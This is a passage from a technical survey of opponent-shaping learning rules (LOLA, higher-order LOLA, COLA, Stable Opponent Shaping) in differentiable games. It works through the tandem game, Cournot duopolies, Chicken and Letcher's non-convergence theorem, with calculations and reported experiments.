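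The zero-sum result does not extend to three players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player whose loss is −(L₁ + L₂) and whose choices affect nobody. The first two players' parts of χ stay the same, so if LOLA leaves an equilibrium in the original game, it also leaves that equilibrium in the new one.

With two players, then, the failure can occur only when their interests partly conflict and partly coincide. It could not have appeared in Foerster and colleagues' tests on matching pennies, because that game is zero-sum.

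### The tandem game

Letcher and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a tandem bicycle whose two riders face opposite directions. They push on the pedals with forces x and y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, so both riders have a loss of (x + y)². Each also finds it easier to pedal forwards, which gives

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x, L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

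Let s = x + y. Both players' gradients are 2(s − 1), so the fixed points are all the pairs with s = 1. Each of them is a Nash equilibrium, because L₁ is a parabola in x with its minimum at x = 1 − y, and the same holds for player 2. They are also stable fixed points, since every entry of H is 2 and uᵀHu = 2(u₁ + u₂)² is never negative. Naive learners converge for any α below ½, because each round multiplies s − 1 by 1 − 4α.

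For LOLA we need χ. Player 2's effect on player 1's loss is ∂L₁/∂y = 2s, and player 1's effect on player 2's gradient is 2, so χ₁ = 4s. By symmetry χ₂ is the same. At an equilibrium both equal 4, so LOLA agents leave. Each player's full update direction is

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)],

where the three terms on the left are the player's own gradient, the correction for the opponent's predicted move, and the shaping term. The direction is zero only when

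s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α).

At α = 0.1 the players come to rest at s = 4/3 instead of 1.

Both players always take the same step, so the difference d = x − y never changes. In terms of s and d, the losses are L₁ = s(s − 1) − d and L₂ = s(s − 1) + d. Naive learners finish at s = 1, where s(s − 1) is zero. LOLA agents from the same starting point finish at s = 4/3, where s(s − 1) is 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, so each agent's loss is 4/9 higher. Letcher and colleagues ran the game 300 times with α = 0.1, from random starting points around the origin. Losses averaged 4/9 under LOLA and 0 under Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), the modified rule they propose.

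The resting point is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could lower its loss by 1/9 by reducing its own force by 1/3 while the other player's force stayed the same. Its own gradient, 0.67, would make it reduce its force, but the correction for the opponent's move (−0.13) and the shaping term (−0.53) cancel that gradient.

LOLA agents reach this point only if α is below ¼. Each round multiplies their distance from it by 1 − 4α(1 − 4α), which is less than 1 below that threshold and greater than 1 above it. At exactly ¼ there is no resting point. Letcher and colleagues state that the resting value of s exceeds 1 for every positive α, but this too holds only below ¼. Above ¼, both players' losses grow without bound. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the tandem game in which LOLA diverged at a step size of 1.

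Foerster and colleagues write η for the step size an agent predicts for its opponent and δ for the agent's own step size. In the tandem game, the resting point is (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η), which depends on η but not on δ. A smaller δ makes the agents approach this point more slowly but does not bring it any closer to the equilibrium.

Nor does the overshoot come from the straight-line approximation in LOLA's derivation. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, differentiated the anticipated loss exactly and obtained a resting point of

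s = (1 − 2η + 4η²)/(1 − 2η)²,

which is 1.31 at η = 0.1, compared with 1.33 for the approximate rule. It grows without bound as η approaches ½. The original LOLA, which lacked the correction for the opponent's predicted move, would rest at 1/(1 − 2η), or 1.25. All three versions include the shaping term, and all three overshoot.

### Two false assumptions

Suppose both players start at x = y = ½, an equilibrium where each has a loss of 0, with α = 0.1. Player 1's update raises x to 0.54. Player 1 models player 2 as a naive learner that will respond by lowering y to 0.492, which would reduce player 1's loss to −0.015. But player 2 makes the same calculation and raises y to 0.54, so each player's loss rises to 0.086.

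Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent pushes forward on the assumption that the other will give way. Letcher's thesis identifies two errors behind it. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. It also assumes that the opponent's next step will already respond to the LOLA agent's new parameters, although the opponent cannot see them until the following round.

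Correcting how LOLA agents model each other is not enough to keep them at an equilibrium. Willi and colleagues prove that agents can leave the equilibria of the tandem game even when their models of each other's updates are mutually consistent.

### One LOLA agent against a naive learner

The first assumption is true if the opponent is naive. The results below are calculations from the two update rules and do not come from a published experiment.

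Let player 1 use LOLA and player 2 follow its own gradient, both with step size α. Player 1's direction is the same as before, 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)], and player 2's is 2(s − 1). Adding the two steps shows that s settles at

s = (1 − α)/(1 − 2α)

for any α below ½, which is 1.125 at α = 0.1. But the players themselves do not settle. At s = 1.125 player 2's gradient is 0.25, so it reduces y by 0.025 every round. Player 1 raises x by 0.025 in the same round, s stays where it is, and player 2 finds the same gradient waiting in the next round.

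Player 1's loss therefore falls by 0.05 per round forever, and player 2's rises by the same amount. If they start at x = y = ½, then after 1,000 rounds player 1's loss is about −50 and player 2's is about 50. The shaping lowers player 1's loss because player 2 does respond, although one round later than in player 1's model.

Here the opponent model prevents convergence, since two naive learners with the same starting point and step size would have settled at s = 1. The failure is different when both players use LOLA, because those agents do converge, but to a worse point.

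Shaping thus benefits an agent that does it alone but harms both agents when both do it. The choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better with LOLA whichever rule the other uses, because a LOLA opponent would otherwise push it back indefinitely. But if both choose LOLA, each has an extra loss of 4/9.

Hutter found the same structure in a published experiment, with SOS in place of naive learning. Over 100 runs of the tandem game, with predicted and actual step sizes of 0.1, two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. Hutter concludes that we should expect people who deploy competing agents to choose LOLA unless there is some coordination over the choice of algorithm.

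The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is kinder, since a naive learner there also gains when its opponent switches to LOLA.

### Two firms with a single equilibrium

The equilibria of the tandem game form an infinite line, so H is not invertible, and the standard theorems on local convergence exclude such points. LOLA also fails without this property, as a textbook market with a single equilibrium shows. The numbers for the market are again worked calculations.

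Two firms choose how much of the same product to make, x and y. The price is 3 − x − y and production costs nothing, so their profits are

x(3 − x − y) and y(3 − x − y).

This is a Cournot duopoly. Each firm's loss is its negative profit, so the gradients are 2x + y − 3 and x + 2y − 3. Both are zero only at x = y = 1, where the price is 1 and each firm earns 1. H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and eigenvalues 3 and 1, so it is invertible and the equilibrium is stable in the strict sense.

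Simple learners do well in this market. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1991 that a broad class of adaptive rules, including fictitious play and repeated best response, converges to the equilibrium of a Cournot duopoly. This result is specific to this kind of game and doesn't show that learners can safely ignore their opponents in general. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a case with a unique but unstable equilibrium in which learners that ignore their opponents keep oscillating.

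For LOLA, the rival's effect on firm 1's loss is x, since each extra unit the rival makes lowers the price of every unit firm 1 sells. Firm 1's effect on the rival's gradient is 1. So χ = (x, y), which is (1, 1) at the equilibrium. If both firms use LOLA and produce the same quantity q, the update is zero when

3(q − 1) − 3α(q − 1) − αq = 0, or q = 3(1 − α)/(3 − 4α).

At α = 0.1 this gives q = 1.038. The price falls to 0.923 and each firm's profit to 0.959. The firms reach this point from any starting quantities, so LOLA converges here as reliably as naive learning. At α = 0.5 each firm would make 1.5 units, and the price and both profits would be zero.

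If only firm 1 uses LOLA, it produces 1.071 units and the naive firm cuts back to 0.964. This time the process settles, because the more firm 1 produces, the less it earns on each additional unit. The table gives a firm's own profit at α = 0.1.

| | Rival is naive | Rival uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm is naive** | 1.000 | 0.930 |
| **Firm uses LOLA** | 1.033 | 0.959 |

The pattern is the same as in the tandem game, with limited gains and losses. LOLA is the better choice in both columns, but the two firms earn less when both choose it than when neither does.

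The one-sided result resembles a familiar case in economics, in which one firm can commit to its output first, knowing that its rival will respond optimally. Here, that leader makes 1.5 units and earns 1.125. A LOLA firm facing a naive rival moves part of the way towards the leader's position, and would reach it exactly at α = 0.5. When both firms use LOLA, both behave like leaders.

### Smaller prediction steps

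One defence of LOLA is that the shift disappears as α shrinks. Letcher and colleagues concede this, but reply that convergence then becomes arbitrarily slow. However, they assume that an agent's own step and the step it predicts for its opponent must shrink together. With separate step sizes, an agent could keep its own step large and shrink only the predicted one.

Shaping also disappears as the predicted step shrinks to zero, because the size of that step multiplies the whole shaping term. The table shows this for the tandem game, with the same α for both steps.

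| α | Resting value of x + y, both LOLA | Extra loss for each, both LOLA | Gain per round against a naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 0.14 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 0.27 |

Letcher's thesis turns the same point into practical advice. LOLA is almost identical to naive learning when both steps are very small, so practitioners may prefer a predicted step of about 1. Results from the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma support this. Letcher and colleagues obtained cooperation with α = 1, whereas every method that Willi and colleagues tried at a rate of 0.03 ended in mutual defection.

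These rates are not comparable across games, because their effect depends on how the parameters represent behaviour. A predicted step of 1 helps LOLA agents in the dilemma but makes them diverge in the tandem game. Someone who does not know the game in advance cannot pick a value that is large enough to shape the opponent's learning without doing harm.

### Leaving a bad equilibrium

A second defence is that an equilibrium may not be worth preserving. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it would be a mistake to give up LOLA's cooperation to protect mutual defection. However, the LOLA agents in experiments on this game avoided mutual defection rather than leaving it, since they started out cooperating about half the time. If the parameters are log-odds, as in Willi and colleagues' version, they would have to be infinite for an agent to defect with certainty.

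Letcher's thesis has an example in which LOLA does leave an equilibrium and both players benefit. The losses are

L₁ = xy − y, L₂ = −xy + x.

The extra terms, −y and x, depend only on the other player's parameter, so ξ is the same as in the bilinear game and the origin is still the only fixed point, with both losses equal to 0. The extra terms do not affect the updates of naive learners, which spiral outwards. The shaping term χ includes them through the opponent's effect on one's own loss, and equals (1, 1) at the origin. At α = 0.1, LOLA agents converge to x = −0.077, y = 0.115, where the losses are about −0.124 and −0.068. Both players are better off than at the origin, and this remains true for any α below ½.

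The same term can help both players or hurt both, depending on the game. In a variant of the two-firm market, the firms sell slightly different products and choose prices x and y instead of quantities, with profits x(3 − 2x + y) and y(3 − 2y + x). The equilibrium price is 1, and each firm earns 2. If both use LOLA with α = 0.1, a calculation like the earlier one gives a price of 1.031 and a profit of 2.030 each. This time both firms earn more than at equilibrium, while their customers pay higher prices.

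In both markets, each firm moves in the direction that would make a naive rival respond in its favour. To make its rival produce less, a firm has to produce more, and to make its rival charge more, it has to raise its own price. When both firms do this, they hurt each other in the first market and help each other in the second. The tandem game is like the first market, because a rider pedals harder to make the other ease off. Reciprocity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to the second, because an agent encourages cooperation partly by rewarding it.

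Chicken is an especially bad case of the first kind. Two drivers head towards each other, each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. Each driver can make the other swerve by going straight. Hutter studied a version in which each agent can also predict the other's move, and found that when both agents tried to steer the other towards their own preferred equilibrium, they could both end up going straight. In Willi and colleagues' experiments with Chicken, LOLA agents that used the straight-line approximation crashed, while agents that used the exact derivative swerved at high look-ahead rates. Chicken was the only game they tried in which the two versions learned to behave differently.

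## Two proposed repairs: consistent models and Stable Opponent Shaping

Two LOLA drivers can crash in Chicken because each expects the other to give way. Researchers have tried to repair LOLA in two ways. Willi and colleagues correct the expectation, so that each agent predicts what the other will actually do. Letcher and colleagues keep LOLA's expectation and weaken the shaping term where it would stop the agents from converging.

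### Models of models

A LOLA agent treats its opponent as a naive learner. If the opponent uses LOLA too, the agent could model it as a LOLA agent instead. But an opponent that reasons the same way has also moved up a level, so the model is wrong again. Higher-order LOLA, or HOLA, keeps repeating the correction. Let h₁ⁿ be player 1's step at order n. Order 0 is the naive step, and each later order responds to the opponent's step at the order below:

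h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)].

Player 2's step has the same form with the roles swapped. Order 1 is the version of LOLA that differentiates the anticipated loss exactly. Willi and colleagues prove that if the steps and their derivatives converge as the order n grows, two agents that use the limiting steps predict each other correctly.

The limit does not always exist. In the tandem game, where LOLA riders push too hard, the equilibria are the points where s = 1, with s = x + y. Willi and colleagues show that at α = 1 each rider's step at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s). At an equilibrium, naive riders (n = 0) stay put, LOLA riders (n = 1) each add 4, second-order riders add 12 and third-order riders add 28.

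A calculation for the tandem game shows that the recursion converges when the step size α is below 3/8. At α = 0.5 it alternates forever, with every odd order adding 1 to each rider's force and every even order from the second on subtracting s. The measurements by Willi and colleagues fit this calculation. As the order rises, the mismatch between an agent's action and a correct response to its opponent falls at α = 0.3, but not at α = 0.5.

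### Solving for consistency directly

Two update functions f₁ and f₂ are consistent if, for all values of the parameters,

f₁ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)] and f₂ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)].

Each function is then the LOLA response to the other, and neither agent has a reason to move up a level. Consistent LOLA (COLA) searches for such a pair without going through the orders one by one. It uses two neural networks, one for each player, which take both players' parameters as input and output that player's step. The networks are trained on parameters sampled at random from a chosen region to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equations. The agents then use the trained networks' steps to learn the game. COLA needs only second derivatives, whereas each extra order of HOLA requires derivatives one order higher. COLA can also find a consistent pair even when HOLA diverges.

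The equations can have several solutions. For the tandem game at α = 1, Willi and colleagues give two, and in each of them both riders use the same function:

f = −½(s − 2) and f = −2(s + 1).

With the first of these, s reaches 2 after one round and stays there. With the second, the distance between s and −1 triples every round, so the riders diverge even though each always predicts the other perfectly. In practice, networks from separate training runs gave similar updates, which converged in the tandem game even at rates where LOLA and HOLA diverged.

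### Why consistent agents still leave an equilibrium

Willi and colleagues disprove Letcher's suspicion that LOLA fails to preserve stable fixed points because it is inconsistent. At s = 1, the two functions above equal ½ and −4, so neither keeps the riders at any equilibrium. Willi and colleagues also prove that, for every positive α, no linear consistent solution preserves more than one of the tandem game's infinitely many equilibria.

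The consistency condition itself shows why. Suppose the players are at an equilibrium and both steps are zero. The player's own gradient ∇₁L₁ is zero there too, so the first equation reduces to

(∇₁f₂)ᵀ∇₂L₁ = 0.

Player 1 can therefore stay where it is only if changing its own parameters would not change player 2's step in a way that affects player 1's loss. Knowing f₂ exactly does not make this true. A COLA agent also keeps LOLA's other false assumption, that the opponent's next step will respond to parameters the opponent has not yet seen.

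Correct prediction does reduce the damage. For α below 3/8, the limit of HOLA in the tandem game brings the riders to rest at

s = (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2,

which costs each of them exactly 2α more than at the equilibrium. At α = 0.1, the resting points for orders 1 to 4 are 1.31, 1.12, 1.19 and 1.16, and the limit is 1.17. The extra loss is 0.2 at the limit and 0.41 for exact LOLA. These figures are calculations from the recursion, but they agree with the finding of Willi and colleagues that COLA and eighth-order HOLA reach similar outcomes, away from the equilibria.

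Consistency has a clearer advantage when steps are large. In the bilinear game, L₁ = xy and L₂ = −xy, the only linear consistent rule multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

1 − α²(3 + 4α²)/(1 + 2α²)²

in each round. This factor is below 1 for every positive α and gets smaller as α grows. At α = 1 it is 2/9, while LOLA's factor is 2. Willi and colleagues prove that LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping both diverge in this game whenever α exceeds 1.

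### Competitive gradient descent is not a shortcut

For a time there seemed to be a formula for consistent agents. In competitive gradient descent (CGD), which Schäfer and Anandkumar proposed in 2019, the players approximate the game around their current parameters by a simpler one and step to its Nash equilibrium. The update is

−α(I + αH_o)⁻¹ξ.

Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed that expanding the inverse as a series gives higher-order LOLA. Willi and colleagues show that it gives higher-order LookAhead instead. The expansion is −α(I − αH_o + α²H_o² − …)ξ, and its first two terms are the LookAhead update. No term contains the shaping term χ. Since every term multiplies ξ, CGD agents stay at the fixed points of a game, including the equilibria of the tandem game. They also give up influence over the opponent's learning, and in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma they defect even at a look-ahead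 rate of 1, where LOLA learns tit-for-tat. (The look-ahead rate is the size of the step an agent predicts for its opponent. In these experiments it is the same as the agent's own step size.)

### What COLA agents learned

Willi and colleagues compared COLA with LOLA, CGD and Stable Opponent Shaping in several small games. One was the Ultimatum game, in which player 1 offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and player 2 can accept the unequal offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Player 2 always earns more by accepting, so naive learners end up with the unequal split. But if player 2 accepts unequal offers less than five-eighths of the time, player 1 earns more by offering the equal split, so a player 2 that considers its influence on player 1 has a reason to reject unequal offers.

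At low look-ahead rates, every method reached the unequal split. At a high rate, only COLA consistently reached the equal split. The authors consider the equal split socially desirable, although it moves $3 from one player to the other and leaves the total at $10.

In Chicken at high look-ahead rates, COLA and CGD agents swerved, while agents using Stable Opponent Shaping or the approximate version of LOLA crashed. In matching pennies at a look-ahead rate of 10, COLA converged, but LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping mostly did not.

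The evidence from the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is weaker. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best possible total loss. The paper describes their strategy in one place as a noisier relative of tit-for-tat, but says in another that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. The networks also solved the consistency equations poorly in this game. At a rate of 0.03, their mismatch was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA, which does not attempt consistency. At a rate of 1, it was 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order HOLA but still not close to zero. The agents that cooperated were therefore only approximately consistent, and exactly consistent ones might behave differently.

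### When both players lead

Economists studied agents that model each other's reactions long before LOLA. In 1924, Bowley introduced the conjectural variation, which is a firm's belief about how its rivals would respond to a change in its own choice. In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023) compare an equilibrium between such firms to a double-sided Stackelberg game, where both players choose as if they were the leader who moves first and the other were the follower who responds. Conjectures are consistent if they match how the other player would actually respond. Calderone and colleagues warn that consistent conjectures need not exist, even when all losses are quadratic.

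Consistency may achieve little, as the market from the previous section shows. Two firms sell x and y units at a price of 3 − x − y. If each firm expects its rival to respond optimally, as a follower would, each makes 1.5 units and expects the rival to make 0.75. Both forecasts are wrong, and the price falls to zero.

Making the forecasts correct does not help. The only consistent linear conjecture is that the rival will make one unit less for every extra unit the firm makes. A firm that believes this thinks its output has no effect on the price, so it expands as long as the price is above zero. If each firm again makes 1.5 units, each has forecast the other's output correctly but earns nothing, whereas each would have earned 1 at the Nash equilibrium. This outcome is a borderline case, because at a price of zero every output looks equally good to a firm.

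Consistent conjectures can also help both players. Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025), in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, revisit an example by Olsder that has the form of price competition:

f₁ = (x₁ − 84)(−12.5x₁ + 21x₂ + 756)

f₂ = (x₂ − 50)(25x₁ − 50x₂ + 560).

Here the players maximise f₁ and f₂. They earn about 20,000 and 6,700 at the Nash equilibrium, 21,400 and 11,400 if player 1 leads, and 32,300 and 19,200 at the consistent conjectural equilibrium. Solving for the conjectures at that last equilibrium shows that player 1 expects player 2 to raise its price by about 0.36 for each rise of 1 in player 1's own price, and player 2 expects player 1 to respond with a rise of 1.2, so both charge more. As with LOLA, mutual influence helps firms that compete on price and hurts firms that compete on quantity.

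Morri and colleagues also propose a way to learn conjectures from data. Before play, the method samples strategies at random, computes each player's best response with some noise, and fits functions that predict the responses. The functions may be straight lines, polynomials or small neural networks. During play, each leader replaces the other players' strategies with its conjectures and follows the gradient of the result.

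This makes convergence much easier to prove. A leader's conjectured objective depends only on its own strategy, so the game splits into separate problems with one loss each, and the leaders' updates can't cycle in response to one another. Morri and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the gradients, noise and step sizes, learning almost surely converges to a local conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium, where each leader's strategy is locally optimal given its conjectures. But this is a weak guarantee about the game itself because, as they point out, any given point is a conjectural equilibrium under some set of conjectures.

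In one of their experiments, two leaders choose positions and a follower places a target halfway between them. A leader earns less the farther it is from the target, and more the farther the other leader is from it. If both are at distance d from the target, each earns 1.5(1 − e^(−d²)) − d², which is 0 when they stand together and peaks at about 0.09 when d is 0.64. Leaders without conjectures treat the target as fixed, move towards it and end up together. Leaders with conjectures settled apart and earned more than 0. The points where they settled were neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria, though some were close to the Stackelberg equilibria.

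Agents can even reach a conjectural equilibrium without modelling each other. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that this can happen when the way sellers experiment with prices biases their estimates of demand.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues start from a different diagnosis, that the shaping term is too strong near an equilibrium. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies it by a number p between 0 and 1:

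ξ_p = (I − αH_o)ξ − pαχ.

This is LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA when p = 1. Any constant positive p still moves the agents off an equilibrium where χ is not zero, so SOS recomputes p in every round, using two constants a and b between 0 and 1.

1. Compute the LookAhead direction, ξ₀ = (I − αH_o)ξ, and the shaping term χ.
2. Test whether −αχ and ξ₀ point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product is positive. If so, set p₁ = 1. If not, set p₁ to a‖ξ₀‖²/|⟨αχ, ξ₀⟩|, or to 1 if that is smaller. Shaping can then cancel at most a fraction a of the movement along ξ₀.
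3. Measure the length of the simultaneous gradient, ‖ξ‖. If it is below b, the agents may be near a fixed point, so set p₂ = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise set p₂ = 1.
4. Let p be the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and replace θ with θ − αξ_p.

The table applies these steps to the tandem game with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, the values Letcher and colleagues used. The directions are the same for both riders, and a positive direction means each rider reduces its force.

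| x + y | LookAhead direction | αχ | p | SOS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | −1.00 |
| 1 (equilibrium) | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.016 | 0.404 | 0.0008 | 0.0157 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 4/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.27 |

At s = 0.5, the shaping and LookAhead terms point in the same direction, so SOS takes a full LOLA step. At s = 4/3, the two terms cancel under LOLA, and the riders therefore stop there. SOS halves the shaping term, so the riders keep moving towards the equilibrium.

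### What the theorems guarantee

Letcher and colleagues prove three results about games in which all players use SOS. All three hold for any choice of a and b, provided α is small enough and the losses are three times continuously differentiable.

The first is local convergence, which means that agents starting close enough to a stable fixed point with invertible H converge to it. Near a fixed point, p equals ‖ξ‖², which is so small that the shaping term has no first-order effect, and SOS behaves like LookAhead. The harder part of the proof shows that all eigenvalues of (I − αH_o)H have positive real parts, so LookAhead converges. In the bilinear game, for example, H has eigenvalues i and −i, so naive learners circle the origin without getting closer to it. Multiplying by I − αH_o changes the eigenvalues to α + i and α − i, and the positive real part α draws the players towards the origin.

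Second, SOS can converge only to fixed points of the game. If the agents converge, the direction ξ_p must shrink to zero. The alignment test ensures that ξ_p keeps at least a fraction 1 − a of the movement along ξ₀, so ξ₀ must also shrink to zero, and for small α this means ξ must be zero. This rules out resting points like LOLA's s = 4/3.

SOS almost surely avoids strict saddles, such as the origin in the game where both players have the loss xy. Each strict saddle has a surrounding region in which the starting points that lead to the saddle have probability zero. LookAhead has the same guarantee.

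The invertibility condition excludes cases where the equilibria form a line. Letcher and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single loss, y², which does not depend on x. Gradient descent from (x₀, y₀) ends at (x₀, 0), so it reaches a minimum, but not (0, 0) unless x₀ = 0, however close to (0, 0) it starts.

None of these theorems specifies how small α must be, and local convergence results don't cover distant starting points. The theorems also apply whether or not a fixed point is good for the players.

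### Experiments with SOS

In the tandem game, Letcher and colleagues found that SOS always reached the equilibria. The local convergence theorem does not cover this result, because H is singular everywhere in that game. Riders displaced along the line of equilibria do not return to their original point. But a direct calculation shows that, with the settings in the table, every SOS step moves s closer to 1 without passing it, wherever the riders start, so they always reach the line. With larger steps they may not, and Willi and colleagues report that SOS diverged in this game at α = 1.

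Letcher and colleagues ran 300 trials of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with memory-one strategies that began near a 50% chance of cooperation. They compared SOS with LOLA, LookAhead, naive learning and two other methods designed to stabilise learning in games, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment. SOS and LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and had almost identical average losses, close to 1, while agents using the other methods mostly defected. SOS's limits on shaping therefore did little harm in this game.

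The experiment used a step size of 1, whereas the theorems assume a small α, so its results are separate evidence and do not illustrate the guarantees. Letcher and colleagues set b to only 0.1 so that SOS would not settle at poor fixed points. The second test for p depends only on the size of the gradient, so it weakens shaping near mutual defection just as it does near tit-for-tat. With a larger b, agents could lose their influence before they escaped the region where both defect.

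The largest test used a generative adversarial network, with six layers of 384 units in each of its two networks, that had to learn a distribution with many separate clusters. Naive learning collapsed onto a few clusters and jumped between them, while SOS, LOLA and the two stabilising methods covered all of them. LookAhead also covered them all, but took much longer. After 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, SOS stayed at the correct distribution but LOLA often moved away from it, as one would expect if LOLA's shaping term keeps disturbing agents that have nearly converged.

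### What the repairs cost

| Method | Information about the opponent | Computation | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order LOLA | Its loss, parameters, step size and order of reasoning | Derivatives one order higher for each level | Remains at equilibria, so agents can leave them |
| COLA | Its loss across the whole training region, and that it uses the same consistent solution | Training two networks before the agents learn | Remains at equilibria, so agents can leave them |
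| Learned conjectures | Samples of its best responses | One function for each ordered pair of players | As strong as the conjectures imply |
| SOS | The same as LOLA, and every player's gradient to calculate p | Slightly more than LOLA | Full when it agrees with LookAhead, and almost none near a fixed point |

Both repairs still need what LOLA needs, which Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, describe as white-box access to the opponent's learning algorithm, rewards and gradients. COLA also needs the opponent to use a matching model, because consistency is defined for a pair of agents. If the opponent is a naive learner, COLA's model of it is wrong, while LOLA's simpler model is correct. Learned conjectures need less information about the opponent, but they require honest best responses collected before play begins, which a competitor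 may have no reason to provide.

Computation limits the two repairs in different ways. Foerster and colleagues note that the third derivatives in second-order LOLA are usually too noisy to estimate from sampled games. COLA avoids them, but Willi and colleagues trained its networks for 120,000 steps on games with two parameters. They leave larger problems and games with more than two players to future work. SOS needs little more computation than LOLA, so its main computational difficulty is the second derivatives it shares with LOLA. Other researchers try to avoid those derivatives. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* replaces the opponent's parameters with a few numbers that describe its beliefs, which can be updated with a simple formula. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the shaping agent updates only after it has watched its opponent learn several times.

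In exchange for stability, SOS mainly loses some of its ability to shape its opponent's learning, and an opponent can exploit this. When a LOLA rider and an SOS rider share the tandem (at α = 0.1), the LOLA rider adds force and the SOS rider reduces its own whenever s is between 1 and 4/3. With the settings in the table, these changes cancel out at s = 1.2, and from then on the LOLA rider's loss falls in every round while the SOS rider's rises. SOS therefore works best when all players have agreed to use it.

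Stability also does not help agents choose between equilibria. In Stag Hunt, two players can each earn 4 by cooperating on a risky hunt or 1 by playing safe, and both outcomes are equilibria. Qiao and colleagues report that LOLA, SOS and CGD all tend to reach the worse one. Their method applies the SOS update to altered losses, L₁ + c₁L₂ and L₂ + c₂L₁. A positive c gives weight to the other player's interests, and the agents learn c during training. In the tandem game, two riders with c = 1 would minimise the same total and settle at s = ½, where each loses ¼ less than at the equilibrium. That point is not an equilibrium of the original game, and a rider who kept c = 1 against a selfish partner would end up making all the concessions.

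## Games in which no reasonable gradient method settles

SOS is guaranteed to converge only when players start close enough to a stable fixed point. Some games have no such point, and in others almost no starting point is close enough. In a 2020 paper on global convergence, Letcher constructed games of both kinds to show that the difficulty comes from the games themselves, so no better learning rule will remove it.

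### Reasonable methods and the guarantee they lack

Letcher considers any rule that computes the next parameters from the current and earlier ones, and calls it "reasonable" if it meets two requirements.

- It rests only at fixed points of the game, where ξ = 0. Anywhere else, some player could still lower its loss by following its gradient.
- It almost surely avoids strict maxima, which are fixed points where H is negative definite (uᵀHu < 0 for every non-zero u). For players who start in a bounded region, there must be settings, such as a small enough learning rate, at which the starting points that lead to a strict maximum have probability zero.

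A reasonable method converges only to fixed points and avoids strict maxima. At a strict maximum, any small change that a player makes alone lowers its loss, so it is hard to imagine a worse place to stop. Both requirements are weak, and a reasonable method need not even be selfish. LOLA fails the first requirement in the tandem game, where it settles away from the fixed points, so a theorem about reasonable methods does not automatically cover LOLA.

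The global guarantee is also modest, because Letcher requires it only in well-behaved games. In these games, every loss must be coercive, meaning that it tends to infinity as the parameters do, so every player does badly if the parameters diverge. The losses must also be analytic (a strong form of smoothness), and H must be invertible at every fixed point. A method is global if, with suitable settings, the parameters stay bounded and converge from any starting point in such games. Gradient descent on a single loss meets this requirement.

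Letcher restricts the games further to "markets", where each player's loss consists of a private term and zero-sum interactions with each other player. Without some restriction the result would be unsurprising, since naive learning in a differentiable game can follow any continuous dynamics. Markets are much more constrained, and they include generative adversarial networks (GANs).

### A game whose only fixed point is a maximum

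A single coercive loss always has a minimum. Because the loss grows without bound far from the origin, its lowest value inside a large enough ball is its lowest value anywhere, and the gradient at that point is zero. In a game, each player's coercive loss also has a minimum, but these minima can be at different points. Where player 1's loss is lowest, player 2 may still have a non-zero gradient and so keep moving.

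Letcher's first game uses this gap:

L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g

L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g

where g = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)]. The sixth powers and g make both losses coercive. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put a strict maximum at the origin. The terms xy and −xy give the players opposite incentives around it, which prevents any other fixed point. Every local Nash equilibrium is a fixed point, so this game has none.

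Theorem 1 follows directly, because any method must do one of four things in this game.

| What the parameters do | What the method lacks |
|---|---|
| Grow without bound, with infinite losses for both players | The global guarantee |
| Converge to the strict maximum | Reasonableness |
| Converge to a point where ξ is not zero | Reasonableness |
| Stay bounded without converging | The global guarantee |

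So no reasonable method is global. Letcher suggests that cycling may be the least bad of the four, though it has practical drawbacks. Whenever training stops, some player still has a non-zero gradient, and agents that keep learning while they act will behave inconsistently, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car.

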